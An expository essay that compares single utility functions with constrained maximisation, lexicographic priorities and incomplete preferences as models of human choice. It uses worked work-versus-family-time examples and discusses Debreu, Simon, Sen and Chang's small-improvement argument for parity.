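# Single utility functions and constrained maximisation as models of human choice

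## Two models of human choice and where their predictions differ

Economists and decision theorists usually describe a person's choices with a utility function, which assigns each option a number so that the person picks the available option with the highest one. Pay, sleep, friendship and a clear conscience all count toward the same number, and enough of one can make up for a loss of another. In a rival model, people pursue some goods within limits set by others. For example, a parent earns as much as possible without missing the children's bedtime, or a shopper buys the cheapest dinner that contains no meat. In stronger versions of this model, some goods have no exchange rate between them, and a person who has to choose between such goods may have no ranking of the options.

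Both models fit much of ordinary behaviour, often equally well. Their predictions differ only under some changes in circumstances.

### Preferences, utility and margins

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes a preference as a subjective evaluation of the form "this person prefers X to Y", as opposed to a judgement of X alone or an impersonal claim that X is better. A person's preferences are complete if, for any two options, the person either prefers one or is indifferent between them. They are transitive if someone who finds X at least as good as Y, and Y at least as good as Z, also finds X at least as good as Z.

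A scalar utility function assigns a number to each option in such a ranking, with higher numbers for preferred options. Such a function exists only if the preferences are complete and transitive, and where quantities vary continuously, those two conditions are not quite enough. Only the order of the numbers matters, so doubling them all leaves every choice the same. Economists once took utility to be an amount of pleasure. Early in the twentieth century, Vilfredo Pareto objected that nobody had an accurate way to measure it, and his successors kept the ranking but stopped interpreting it as pleasure. A person can therefore have a utility function without pursuing happiness or doing any arithmetic.

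*Against utility functions*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that nobody can know or compute utilities precisely or quickly enough to act on them. One reader replied that this is a problem for a mind that explicitly calculates utilities, but not for a utility function used to describe someone's choices. The reply seems right, but anyone who defends the function this way has to show that it describes those choices well, and a rival description may do so equally well or better.

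A person's margin is the rate at which they would give up a little of one good for a little of another, given what they have now. If $20 is just enough to persuade someone to give up one more hour at home, their margin is $20 an hour. The margin usually depends on how much of each good they have, so someone who already sees little of their family will ask for more. A smooth utility function implies a definite margin for every combination of goods, and much of the dispute is over whether people have one.

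### Everyone maximises under some constraint

Both models describe constrained maximisers, so calling one camp "maximisers" and the other "constrained maximisers" does not distinguish them. The textbook consumer picks the best bundle of goods whose total cost does not exceed their income. Income and the number of hours in the week are external constraints, meaning limits in the world on what anyone can choose.

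In a December 2021 post on Andrew Gelman's statistics blog, Phil Price gives an example in which someone discovers a constraint halfway through a task. A game-show contestant has thirty seconds to fetch something from a room and will earn $100 for every ounce it weighs. The contestant grabs an anvil, realises that nobody could haul it back in time, drops it and leaves with a book. The contestant's goal never changed, but they had misread the problem as "find the heaviest object", when it was to find the heaviest object that one can carry back in thirty seconds.

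Price mainly wanted to argue for the single scale. Suppose one phone is fast and expensive with a long battery life, another is fast and cheap with a short one, and a third is slow and cheap with a long one. Price said a buyer can't choose among them just by preferring the speed of one and the price of another. To name a favourite, the buyer has to combine all the attributes into one "preference function". His readers objected that if some phone is best on every count, the buyer has no trade-off to make. They added that preferring A among four phones only requires preferring it to each of the other three, and the preferences among those three could even run in a circle. Another reader brought up the Golden Rule, which forbids some acts and leaves all the others unranked. Price agreed that nobody has to look for the best option, but held that anyone who does needs a common scale.

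His argument shows less than he wants it to, because a person can find a favourite by comparing options without having a rate of exchange between their qualities. For example, a buyer can rule out every phone whose battery dies before evening and then take the cheapest of the rest. This procedure always produces a favourite (ties aside), yet the buyer never decides how many dollars an hour of battery life is worth.

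The battery rule is a self-imposed limit, meaning a floor, ceiling or prohibition that people apply to their own choices even when other options are available. The shop would still sell the buyer a phone that fails the rule. Nobody disputes that budgets limit choice. The disagreement is over whether people really choose by self-imposed limits as well, and whether all the goods they care about can be measured on one scale.

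### Four structures

In the textbook model, a person has a single utility function that assigns a number to each option, and they choose the option with the highest utility from F, the set of options that external constraints allow. The utility function captures all the person's trade-offs. The model has predictive content because it assumes that changes in prices or wages change F but not the utility function.

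With one goal under self-imposed limits, the person maximises something narrower (income, say) over the options that are both in F and permitted by the person's own rule. The resulting trade-offs are unusual by textbook standards. Well above the floor, more of the protected good adds nothing, so the person would trade an hour of it for a cent, but at the floor they would not give up any more for any sum. Economists can still compute a shadow price, which is how much more of the goal the person would get if the floor dropped by one unit. This measures how much of the goal the person forgoes because of the limit, not a price at which they would sell.

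Lexicographic preferences rank options the way a dictionary orders words. Any gain in the first good outweighs every gain in the second, and the second matters only to break ties. In its pure form this is a very strange way to live, because someone who ranked family time first would never work an hour that they could spend at home, whatever the pay. In a milder version, family time has priority only up to a threshold, so the person first brings it up to 50 hours a week and then earns as much as possible. This predicts the same choices as a floor of 50 hours, provided 50 hours are available. If illness leaves only 40 usable hours, the person with the lexicographic ranking spends all 40 with the family. For the person with the floor, every option breaks the rule, and the model makes no prediction unless somebody adds a rule for emergencies.

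Finally, preferences may be incomplete, so that for some pairs of options a person neither prefers one to the other nor is indifferent between them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two possible examples: the death of two acquaintances against the death of one friend, and the destruction of the pyramids at Giza against the extinction of the giant panda. It also distinguishes three kinds of incompleteness. In the first, the person has a complete underlying ranking but has not yet thought hard enough to find it. In the second, further thought could complete the ranking in several different ways, with nothing to determine which. In the third, the ranking may never be completed, because the person cannot compare the options' different advantages on a common scale.

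People may have to choose even when they haven't finished judging their options, which Sen (1997), in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, calls "decisional inescapability". A person with incomplete preferences can still avoid any option that is worse than another one on offer. Several options may remain, and the person's preferences don't determine which of them the person takes.

In moral philosophy, David Gauthier used "constrained maximisation" in a different sense, to mean a disposition to cooperate. He was addressing the prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does best by cheating while the other keeps the bargain, so both cheat and both end up worse off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism* explains that people escape this problem by disposing themselves to act morally whenever others are so disposed, because they can then trust one another. By 2013 Gauthier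 had stopped describing the parties as constrained maximisers and called them Pareto-optimisers, people who seek an outcome where no one can gain without someone else losing. Gauthier's constraint depends on what other people are like and is meant to serve the person's own preferences better. It doesn't address whether those preferences fit on one scale. The limits in the rival model of choice would apply just as well to someone who never had to bargain with anybody.

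### Two senses of "incompatible"

People who doubt the single scale often say that human goods are incompatible, and the word covers two quite different complaints.

Sometimes a person cannot have both of two goods. An hour at the office is an hour away from home, and a job in Lisbon rules out a job in Oslo. This can hurt a great deal, but a scalar model can easily represent it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that most formal work on preference assumes the alternatives exclude one another, since otherwise it is unclear what a preference is about. Someone who prefers a dog to a cat may mean a dog and no cat over a cat and no dog, or may already own a cat and want both. Once each option describes the whole situation, each can be given a score, and the model's prediction is the option with the highest one. The person may still regret giving up an option that scored lower.

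The other complaint is that the goods have no exchange rate, and this one does threaten the model. It comes in degrees. A person might have rates that fail to fit together. Say that someone at a given point in life would swap one hour of family time for $20, or the same hour for two hours of sleep, in small amounts and in either direction. One utility function then implies that an hour of sleep is worth $10 to them. If they insist on $20, no smooth utility function yields all three rates. Or a person might refuse some swap at any rate, as someone does who will not sell a vote. Incompatible margins is a convenient name for both cases. Beyond them lie incommensurable options, two options of which neither is better and which are not equally good either. (Some philosophers use "incommensurable" more narrowly, for things that no common unit can measure.)

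A long list of painful choices is therefore weak evidence against a single utility function, because scarcity produces painful choices for everybody. The relevant evidence is how people respond when the terms of a choice change.

### A worked example: paid work and family time

A person divides 100 waking hours a week between paid work (h hours) and family (f hours), so h + f = 100. To begin with, all income comes from work and equals the hourly wage w times h.

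Person A values income and f on one scale and maximises ln(income) + ln(f). The natural logarithm, ln, rises ever more slowly, so each extra dollar of income or hour of f adds less to the score than the one before. Person B maximises income but keeps f at 50 or more.

A and B both work 50 hours whether the wage is $10 or $200 an hour. A's score is ln(wh) + ln(100 − h), which equals ln(w) + ln(h) + ln(100 − h). The wage appears only in ln(w), which is the same whatever h is, so it cannot affect the choice. The rest is largest when h(100 − h) is largest, at h = 50. B works every hour that the floor allows, which is also 50. For A, a raise has two effects that cancel. Each hour at home now means giving up more pay, which is a reason to work more, but A is also richer, which is a reason to spend more time at home. The exact cancellation is special to this function, and with most others the wage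 would have some effect. Even so, someone who saw only B's steady 50 hours could not tell that they came from a floor.

Suppose the wage stays at $20 and both receive a gift of $400 a week, whatever they do. If A still worked 50 hours, A would have $1,400 and 50 hours of family time. An extra hour with the family adds about 1/f to A's score and an extra dollar adds about 1/income, so A's margin would be income divided by f, or $28 an hour. This is more than the wage, so A works less until the margin falls to $20. That happens at 40 hours of work, with $1,200 of income and 60 hours of family time. In general, A works 50 − G/(2w) hours, where G is the gift. B still works 50 hours, because the gift doesn't change B's floor and, once the floor is met, B still wants only more income.

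Now suppose there is no gift, but medical treatment takes up 20 hours, leaving 80. A still splits the time in half, with 40 hours for work and 40 for the family. B keeps the 50 family hours and works 30. A now works more than B, whereas after the gift A worked less.

| Hours available | Wage | Weekly gift | A works | B works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | any | none | 50 | 50 |
| 100 | $20 | $400 | 40 | 50 |
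| 80 | $20 | none | 40 | 30 |
| 80 | $20 | $400 | 30 | 30 |

In the last row, the gift and the treatment arrive together, and both A and B drop from 50 hours to 30. An observer who saw them only before and after this double change could not tell A from B, despite the large response.

Wage changes don't distinguish A from B when neither has other income, but they do when both receive the $400 gift. A then works 30 hours at $10, 40 hours at $20 and 45 hours at $40, while B works 50 hours at every wage. Whether an observer can separate the models depends on which variation they see, and hardly at all on the number of observations. With no other income, A and B would be as indistinguishable after ten thousand weeks of wage changes as after two.

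A Person C who cares only about money, but whose contract caps work at 50 hours, could produce the same records as B. C works 50 hours at every wage and after the gift, just as B does, although B's limit is self-imposed. The short week distinguishes them, because C keeps working 50 hours and lets family time fall to 30. Any such test calls for caution, because Sen argues that people's preferences may depend on how a choice comes about, including who makes it. A person might respond quite differently to hours that a doctor takes away than to hours given up freely.

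The gift and the short week rule out A's function as an account of B, but not every scalar function. A function that drops steeply enough below 50 family hours would also predict B's hours at any wage B is likely to meet.

Incomplete preferences are even harder to identify from choices. Suppose Person D cares about ln(income) + a × ln(f) but has no settled value for the weight a, and is sure only that it lies between ½ and 2. D prefers one week to another only when it is better under every weight in that range. With 100 hours and no gift, D could choose anything from about 33 to 67 hours of work, because D prefers no other option to any of these. After the $400 gift at $20 an hour, the range is 20 to 60. In the 80-hour week it is roughly 27 to 53. Every figure in the table for A and for B falls inside the matching range, so D could make the same choices as either of them. Only a choice outside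 the range, such as 65 hours after the gift, would contradict the model. A better test is to offer D two weeks, one with 40 hours of work and one with 60, and then add $5 to one of them. If D had been indifferent, D would now choose the week with the extra $5, but if D cannot rank the two weeks, D will still be undecided.

This difference matters to anyone who infers values from behaviour, such as an economist forecasting the effect of a cash benefit or a computer program learning what its user wants by observation. Suppose the observer has seen only wage changes and chooses A's function because it is the standard one. The observer would predict that $400 a week would lead B to spend ten more hours with the family, when in fact B's family time would not increase. If asked to plan B's 80-hour week, the observer would assign 40 hours to work, taking away ten of the family hours that B had set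 out to protect.

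## What a single utility function can and cannot represent

When the options are few, a utility function can represent a person's preferences as long as they are complete and transitive. A person with ten options can rank them, allowing ties, and number them from the bottom. Both conditions are necessary. If someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, their preferences are not transitive, and no three numbers can be assigned so that A's is larger than B's, B's larger than C's and C's larger than A's. If someone has no ranking of A and B, their preferences are not complete, and any two numbers would wrongly imply either a preference or a tie. When quantities vary continuously, a third condition is needed.

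### Debreu's theorem

In 1954 the economist Gerard Debreu proved that complete, transitive and continuous preferences over bundles of goods always have a continuous utility function. His first proof contained a gap, which he later closed. Continuity means that small enough changes to two bundles don't alter a strict preference between them. Formally, if every bundle in a sequence is at least as good as Y, and the sequence converges to X, then X is at least as good as Y. The same must hold for "at most as good".

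The role of continuity is easiest to see when more of each good is always better. A bundle here consists of hours of family time, f, and income in hundreds of dollars, so (4, 9) is four hours and $900. A balanced bundle (t, t) is worse than (4, 9) when t is small and better when t is large. If preferences are continuous, the person is indifferent between the two bundles at some t in between, and this t can serve as the utility of (4, 9). For Person A, who maximises ln(income) + ln(f), it is 6, because 6 × 6 equals 4 × 9.

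A person with lexicographic preferences who puts family time first is never indifferent between (4, 9) and a balanced bundle. Every balanced bundle with t above 4 is better than (4, 9) because it has more family time, and every one with t below 4 is worse. At t = 4 the family time is equal, so income decides, and (4, 4) is worse. Continuity fails because the balanced bundles with t above 4 are all better than (4, 9), but (4, 4), which they approach as t falls to 4, is worse.

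### Why strict priority has no utility function

No other construction can produce a utility function for lexicographic preferences, even a discontinuous one, if both goods vary continuously. Suppose a function U did represent these preferences, and write U(f, m) for the utility of f family hours and m dollars.

1. Pick any amount of family time f. The person prefers f hours with $1 to f hours with nothing, so U(f, 1) is larger than U(f, 0). Between these two numbers lies an interval that belongs to f.
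2. Pick a larger amount g. The person prefers g hours with nothing to f hours with $1, so U(g, 0) is larger than U(f, 1). The interval for g therefore lies entirely above the interval for f, and no two intervals overlap.
3. Every interval contains a rational number, meaning a fraction of two whole numbers. Choose one from each. Since the intervals do not overlap, different amounts of family time get different rationals.
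4. There are too few rationals for this. Mathematicians can arrange all the rationals in a list, with a first, a second and so on, but no list contains every amount of time between 0 and 100 hours. Given any such list, one can write down an amount that differs from the first entry in its first decimal place, from the second in its second, and so on, and this amount is missing from the list.

So U cannot exist. The argument never uses continuity of U, which is why it also excludes functions with jumps.

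The result depends on family time being continuous. If family time, f, comes in whole hours and weekly income stays below $10,000, the function 10,000 × f + income represents the same priority, because one more hour outweighs any difference in income. If family time is measured in minutes, each minute needs a weight of 10,000, which is 600,000 per hour, and the weight per hour grows without bound as the units shrink. The theorem concerns the full ranking, most of which nobody observes. Real records come in hours and cents, so nobody can use them to show that a person's preferences lack a utility function in this sense.

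Georgescu-Roegen (1954), in *Choice, Expectations and Measurability*, argued that a hierarchy of wants describes choice realistically. He rejected the assumption that a utility function always exists, calling it the "ordinalist fallacy". In such a hierarchy, someone short of drinking water picks the option that relieves thirst, whatever else is on offer. A less urgent want affects the choice only once the thirst is met or if the options relieve it equally. He was arguing against the Archimedean axiom, the assumption that something else can always make up for a small loss of any good, or a small risk of losing it. Stahn (2006), in *Ordre lexicographique, besoins et préférences dans l'œuvre de Georgescu-Roegen*, judges that Georgescu-Roegen did not complete the argument, and uses lattice theory, a branch of mathematics, to strengthen it.

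Ranked wants still have a numerical representation if each option's score can be a list of numbers, compared entry by entry as words are ordered in a dictionary. John Chipman developed a utility theory of this kind in 1960. Georgescu-Roegen's case rules out a single real number for each option, and with it the assumption that every want can be traded off against every other at some rate.

### A floor needs only one jump

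Person B, who maximises income but keeps family time at 50 hours or more, departs much less from the textbook model than someone with a strict priority. If weekly income is always below $1 million, B's utility can equal income in weeks with less than 50 family hours and income plus 1,000,000 in all other weeks. Every week that meets the floor then scores higher than every week that doesn't, and income ranks the weeks within each group. B's preferences are discontinuous at 50 hours, so no continuous function represents them, but a function with one jump does. A lexicographic person's utility would have to jump at every level of family time, which is impossible because the number line cannot hold uncountably many non-overlapping gaps.

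Economists often prefer a function without jumps, and a common substitute is a penalty:

income − K × max(0, 50 − f)

The second term is zero when family time is at least 50 hours. Below that, it subtracts K dollars for every missing hour. In a 100-hour week at wage w, each hour of work up to the fiftieth adds w dollars to the score, and each further hour adds w − K. If K is larger than the wage, 50 hours of work is best, as it is for B. If K is smaller, working all 100 hours is best.

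If K = 30, 50 hours of work at $20 an hour scores 1,000, while 100 hours scores 2,000 minus a penalty of 1,500, or 500. At $40 an hour, 50 hours scores 2,000 and 100 hours scores 4,000 − 1,500 = 2,500. The function that fitted B at $20 therefore predicts that B will give up all family time at $40. An observer with records at $20 could not have foreseen this, because any K above 20 fits those records equally well.

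So the penalty form describes a different person from B, one who would sell protected hours for anything above $30 each but has never been offered that much. With a large enough K, this person makes the same choices as B at every wage B is likely to be offered. But no finite K reproduces B's choices at every wage, because each one sets a wage above which the person would sell protected hours.

### The shadow price of the floor

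Economists can attach a price to B's floor without changing B's goal, using a Lagrange multiplier. This method adds to the goal a number λ times the amount by which the person exceeds the limit, and then finds the λ at which there is no reason to work more or less. B's income is wh, where h is hours of work, and family time exceeds the floor by 100 − h − 50 = 50 − h. The combined expression is

L = wh + λ(50 − h)

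One more hour of work changes L by w − λ, which is zero when λ = w. Since λ is positive, the method also requires B to leave no slack, which gives h = 50. The shadow price of the floor is therefore the wage, which a direct check confirms. If the floor fell from 50 hours to 49, B would work one more hour and earn w more.

When B earns $10 an hour the shadow price is $10, and when B earns $200 it is $200, though B's attitude to family time is the same in both cases. The shadow price measures what an employer pays for the hour. The penalty must exceed the wage, w, because B would gain w by breaking the floor for an hour.

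Without other income, Person A's marginal value of family time at the chosen 50 hours also equals the wage. An economist who looked only at that point would value an hour of family time at $20 for both people. A would actually trade at about that rate. A would accept a neighbour's offer of $25 for one extra hour of work, because anything above about $20.41 makes up for the lost hour. B would refuse the extra hour even for $2,500.

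The shadow price also cannot replace the floor. Suppose a planner replaces B's rule with a fixed value of $20 for every hour of family time. At a wage of $20, a week with h hours of work is worth 20h + 20(100 − h), which is $2,000 for any h. The planner would think B is indifferent between working all 100 hours and not working at all, and would predict that B works all 100 hours after a raise to $21.

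### When the floor cannot be met

B's rule forbids weeks with fewer than 50 family hours but does not rank them, so it makes no prediction if illness leaves B only 40 usable hours. A utility function has to rank those weeks, so anyone who writes B's rule as a utility function adds a ranking to it, possibly without noticing.

The functions above make quite different additions. The jump function ranks all forbidden weeks by income, so in the short week it predicts 40 hours of work and no family time. A function with a penalty above the wage predicts no work and 40 hours with the family. Another possible addition lowers the floor to half of the available time once 50 hours are out of reach, which gives 20 hours of work and 20 with the family. The table shows the hours of work that each version predicts.

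| Treatment of weeks with less than 50 family hours | 100 hours, $20 wage | 100 hours, $40 wage | 40 hours, $20 wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked by income (jump function) | 50 | 50 | 40 |
| Penalty of $30 per missing hour | 50 | 100 | 0 |
| Penalty of $100 per missing hour | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Floor drops to half the available time | 50 | 50 | 20 |

All four versions agree on the ordinary week at $20, and three agree on both ordinary weeks. B's behaviour before the illness doesn't favour any of those three over the others. The large penalty matches the milder priority of the previous section, in which family time comes first up to 50 hours. That priority has no utility function, because below 50 hours it is lexicographic and the proof above applies. But the penalty form predicts the same choice in every such week, as long as the wage stays below K. A utility function can therefore predict a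 person's choices even when no utility function represents their ranking.

### Acceptable levels

Simon proposed in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) that people who find no option good enough may lower their standards or look for options they had not considered. More persistent people search more and settle less. B might accept 35 family hours during the illness, or ask whether a nurse could give the treatment at home with the family there.

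Simon considered a person who pursues several values with "no common denominator", such as someone comparing two jobs by salary, climate, pleasantness of the work and prestige. This person sets an acceptable level for each value and calls a job satisfactory if it reaches all of them. If they examine jobs one at a time, they take the first satisfactory one. Unlike B, who still maximises income once the floor is met, Simon's chooser maximises nothing, and may miss a job that is better in every respect because a satisfactory one came first.

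A single utility function can describe even this, by assigning 1 to satisfactory jobs and 0 to the rest. But the function is of little use. It treats all satisfactory jobs as ties, so the order of the search determines which one the person takes, and Simon admitted he had no general theory of that order. In his model, the level a person finds acceptable also changes with experience, rising when good options are easy to find and falling when they are hard to find. The function would have to change with it, whereas the textbook model's predictions depend on keeping the function fixed.

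Simon proposed the model because people do not have the information or computing power that full maximisation requires. He estimated that sixteen moves in the middle of a chess game allow about 10²⁴ variations. In two positions he tried, looking for a clearly good move instead of the best one cut the number to examine to fewer than 100. He also gave students and friends a problem in which the pay-off depended heavily on an uncertain event. They disliked an option that promised either a very large profit or ruin, and tried to invent new options that depended less on the event. He called this evidence crude, and the paper did not test how often people choose by acceptable levels.

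His own appendix shows that maximising a single quantity, here the expected sale price, can also produce an acceptable level. A house seller receives one offer a day and must accept or refuse it on the spot. The best minimum price for each day is what the seller can expect to get by refusing that day's offer and continuing optimally. Suppose the seller has three days, and offers are equally likely to be anywhere between $10,000 and $20,000. On the last day the seller takes any offer, which brings $15,000 on average, so the second day's minimum is $15,000. Half of the second day's offers exceed that, and those average $17,500. A seller who refuses the first offer can therefore expect ½ × $17,500 + ½ × $15,000 = $16,250, which is the first day's minimum.

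A seller who cares only about money, and maximises it throughout, may refuse $16,000 on Monday and accept it on Tuesday. To an observer, this looks like a standard that gives way under pressure. Simon objected that real sellers seldom know the chances of future offers, so they start high and adjust by feel. Even so, someone's use of a floor does not by itself show that the good it protects cannot be compared with other goods on a common scale.

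### Incomplete preferences need several functions

A single utility function ranks every pair of options, so it cannot exactly represent a person's incomplete preferences, which leave some pairs unranked. Theorists represent these preferences with a set of functions instead. The person considers X at least as good as Y if and only if every function in the set assigns X a number at least as high as Y's.

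Person D, for example, gives family time a weight a somewhere between ½ and 2. D's set contains ln(income) + a × ln(f) for every such a, but the two functions with a = ½ and a = 2 are enough to compare any two weeks. The difference in score between two weeks is linear in a, so a week that scores higher under both functions also scores higher for every a in between.

One week offers $1,200 and 40 family hours, and a second offers 60 family hours and a lower income. For a person with a single utility function, there is one income for the second week that makes the two equally good. For A it is $800. For D it is about $980 under the function with a = ½ and about $533 under the function with a = 2. Above $980 D prefers the second week, below $533 D prefers the first, and in between D does not rank them. Because this range is wide, adding $5 to one of two unranked weeks usually leaves them unranked.

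A's function is the one with a = 1. Whenever D prefers one week to another, A does too, so A's function includes all of D's preferences. It also ranks thousands of pairs that D does not rank. An analyst who fitted a single function to D would get D's real preferences right but invent rankings for the other pairs, and could not tell from the function which rankings were real.

Robert Aumann began the study of incomplete preferences over lotteries, which are options with uncertain results, in 1962. In standard theory, a person ranks lotteries by expected utility, the probability-weighted average of the utilities of their prizes. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, proved that if a person's preferences satisfy the usual axioms apart from completeness, a set of utility functions represents them. The person finds one lottery at least as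 good as another when its expected utility is at least as high under every function in the set. The proof assumes that the space of prizes is compact, which roughly means that it includes its edges and does not extend to infinity. The set is unique only in a precise sense, because different sets can represent the same preferences, just as adding A's function to D's two would change nothing.

*Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* examines a more general setting, in which the options are anything that can be mixed in given proportions. A set of utility functions can represent a person's preferences in this setting only if they meet a continuity condition. This condition is also sufficient when a countable number of dimensions describes the options. When the number is uncountable, a person could satisfy both the continuity condition and the main axiom of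 expected utility and still have preferences that no set of such functions represents.

Any transitive preferences can be represented by a set of functions. For each option Z, take a function equal to 1 for everything at least as good as Z and 0 for everything else. Together these functions reproduce the preferences exactly, but they only restate them, so they add no information about pairs of options that the observer has not already seen. The theorems about lotteries are more useful because a few observed comparisons restrict what the person can prefer among other lotteries. The next section covers the philosophical arguments about whether a rational person may have incomplete preferences at all.

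### The last apple

Amartya Sen described a dinner guest who follows a clear rule but whose choices fit no ordinary ranking. When the fruit basket holds one apple, the guest takes nothing. When it holds two, the guest takes one. The first choice implies that the guest prefers taking nothing to taking an apple, and the second implies the reverse. The guest's preferences are still complete and clear. The guest likes apples but observes a limit, "never take the last one", and whether this limit applies depends on what else is available.

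The paradox arises because a utility function, as economists ordinarily use it, gives an option the same number whatever else is on the menu. A fixed floor such as B's causes no difficulty, since a week with 45 family hours breaks it whatever the other options are. A limit that refers to the other options does cause difficulty, as does one that depends on who makes the choice. Sen raised the latter possibility. A guest who would never take the last apple, for example, might happily eat it if the host put it on their plate.

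Defenders of the single function can reply by describing the options more fully. "The last apple" and "an apple with others left in the basket" are different options, since taking the last one is rude. If the ordinary apple has a utility of 2, nothing has a utility of 1 and the last apple has a utility of 0, the guest's choices consistently maximise utility. The same method works for the host, if we distinguish an apple that the guest took from one that the guest received. This reply is reasonable because people do care about manners, and a description that leaves them out omits part of what the guest is choosing.

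However, this method of redescribing options has no natural limit. If we can count an apple as a different option whenever someone's choices seem inconsistent, no choices will ever be inconsistent. In the extreme case, a utility function can assign 1 to whatever a person does in each situation and 0 to every alternative. Any behaviour maximises a function built this way, even that of a robot that only twitches.

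### What redescription costs

In the apple example, a utility function rules out fewer patterns of choice as the options are defined more finely. Suppose the guest faces five baskets, holding one to five apples, and each time either takes an apple or leaves them all. There are 2⁵ = 32 possible patterns. Leaving ties aside, a utility function that ignores the menu allows only two of them, because the guest must either always take an apple or never take one. If the last apple counts as a separate option, the function allows four, because the guest may take or leave the last apple and, separately, may always or never take one from the other four baskets. If the apple in each basket counts as its own option, the function allows all 32.

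The middle version fits the choices of Sen's guest and still excludes 28 of the 32 patterns. After seeing what the guest does with one apple and with two, an observer can predict the choices from the other three baskets. The last version fits all 32 patterns, so even after seeing four choices, an observer cannot predict the fifth. A redescription therefore loses little predictive power if it adds one feature, applies it everywhere and keeps it fixed when new choices come in, but loses all of it if the observer adds another feature after each failure.

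*Applying utility functions to humans considered harmful*, a LessWrong post, grants that some "insanely complex" utility function could model a person's preferences, but argues that what matters is which model is most useful and least likely to mislead. One reader replied that economists predict behaviour well with very simple utility functions, predicting, for instance, that people buy less of a good when its price rises. Another reader thought that prediction trivial. The successes the first reader had in mind come from simple functions, so they don't support a function flexible enough to have fitted the opposite result.

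The penalty form runs the same risk. An observer who sets K = 30 when B's wage is $20 will mispredict B's choice at $40. The observer can then raise K to 50, and to 300 when the wage reaches $200. Each new K fits every past week, but B's next large raise may prove it wrong. The claim that B has a floor at 50 hours predicts all of these weeks without adjustment, and a single week in which B sold a family hour would refute it.

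But limits, like utility functions, can be made to fit any choice. An observer can explain anything a person does by supposing that they had forbidden themselves everything else, and can explain any exception to B's floor by adding a clause that permits it. Person D's model also becomes harder to refute as the range of weights grows. To test any of these models, an observer has to decide in advance which features of an option count and how far the limits or weights may move. In budget experiments, for example, economists describe each option only by the quantities of goods in it, then check whether any single well-behaved function fits all of a person's choices.

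## Arguments that some goods have no exchange rate

A person can value many different things and still rank all of their options. In *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, Wang (2025) describes a consumer who finds three apples and four oranges exactly as good as one apple and seven oranges. This consumer would swap two apples for three oranges, and a utility function gives both bundles the same number. Another consumer might prefer neither bundle without finding them equally good. Both consumers are comparing the same fruit, so the difference lies in their preferences. *Incommensurability and Valuation in Law* likewise separates the claim that human values are diverse from the claim that no single metric measures all goods.

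Caring about only one thing doesn't guarantee a complete ranking either. John Stuart Mill held that pleasures differ in quality as well as amount. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* notes that someone who valued only pleasure might therefore be unable to compare two very different pleasures.

Very different goods are also easy to compare when one option is excellent and the other dreadful. A brilliant career in music is better than a miserable one in law, even if the lawyer does more to protect people's rights. According to an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, the philosopher Donald Regan used cases like this to argue for a common measure, since the musical career is better overall without being better in every respect. But a rough measure is enough to rank options this far apart. Person D, whose weight on family time could be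 anywhere from ½ to 2, can easily rank two weeks when one is far better than the other, and leaves only closer pairs unranked.

### The small-improvement argument

The best-known argument for incommensurable options uses a case from the philosopher Joseph Raz, in which someone must choose between a successful career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist. *The Possibility of Parity* (Chang 2002) named the argument and set out its general form. The version below uses a $1,000 raise as the improvement.

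1. Neither career is better than the other.
2. The legal career with an extra $1,000 a year is better than the legal career without it.
3. The legal career with the extra $1,000 is still not better than the musical career.
4. If the two original careers were equally good, anything better than the legal career would also be better than the musical one. The extra $1,000 would then make the legal career better than the musical one, which contradicts step 3.
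5. So the original careers are not equally good, and neither is better. They are incommensurable options.

No scalar function fits the judgements in steps 1 to 3. If neither career scores higher, their scores are equal, so any increase in the lawyer's score puts it above the clarinettist's. In 1958, R. Duncan Luce published an older version of the argument, about what a person prefers rather than what is better, and credited it to Howard Raiffa. The test that added $5 to one of Person D's two weeks was a version of that argument.

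The argument depends on step 3, a judgement that a reader may not share. Chang therefore gives an abstract version that needs no verdict on any particular pair of careers. It assumes that a high enough salary would make the legal career clearly better than the musical one, that a low enough salary would make it clearly worse, and that a single dollar can never turn a worse career into a better one. Then at some salary in between, the legal career is neither better nor worse than the musical one. The two cannot be equally good at that salary, say $90,000, because the legal career would then be better at $90,000.50 and worse at $89,999.50, and a single dollar would turn a worse career into a better one, contradicting the assumption.

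This version resembles an ancient puzzle about heaps. Removing one grain never seems to stop a heap from being a heap, yet removing grains one by one eventually does. Chang denies that her argument is a puzzle of this kind, but one rival explanation of the careers case starts from the resemblance.

### What the careers case shows

Raz takes the result literally. He thinks it is false that the legal career is better, worse or equally good, and that the two do not compare in any other way. Philosophers call such options incomparable. If Raz is right, the scalar model fails for these pairs, and an analyst would need a set of utility functions, as for Person D.

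Using a set of utility functions instead of a single one has its own consequences, as a puzzle by the philosopher Caspar Hare shows. In it, a person must choose between two gambles on a coin toss that will decide their career.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Gamble X | Law with an extra $1,000 | Music with an extra $1,000 |
| Gamble Y | Music | Law |

However the coin lands, the person cannot rank what X gives against what Y gives. But X offers the same two careers at the same odds as Y, with $1,000 added. Hare thinks the person should choose X, though philosophers still disagree. Anyone who applies expected utility theory with a set of utility functions has to agree with Hare, because X has the higher expected utility under every function in the set.

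Chang accepts that neither career is better and that they are not equal, but she denies that this makes them incomparable. She proposes a fourth relation, "on a par". Her argument starts from Mozart and a very bad sculptor, who are comparable because Mozart is plainly more creative. She then imagines the sculptor improving in tiny steps, each in a single respect, until he is as good as Michelangelo. She assumes that so small a step can't make two comparable artists incomparable. Mozart and Michelangelo must then be comparable, although neither is more creative and they are not equally creative.

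Boot rejects this premise and sides with Raz. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, argues that the chain works only by exploiting vagueness, as the puzzle about heaps does. The premise does seem hard to defend. Somewhere along the chain, a tiny improvement to the sculptor means Mozart is no longer the more creative of the two, and it is unclear why such an improvement could never make them incomparable.

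Parity would be as damaging to a scalar utility function as incomparability. In *Parity, interval value, and choice*, Chang argues that assigning each option an interval of numbers can't represent parity either. Padoan (2026), in *On the Possibility of Parity*, treats values with several dimensions as vectors, which are lists of numbers. Parity and incomparability look much the same to someone who only observes choices, because in both cases a person might take either option, and adding a small bonus to one need not settle the choice. The distinction matters more for whether the choice can be justified. Chang thinks that a choice can be justified only if the options are comparable, while Sen's maximiser needs only to avoid choosing an option that is worse than another available one.

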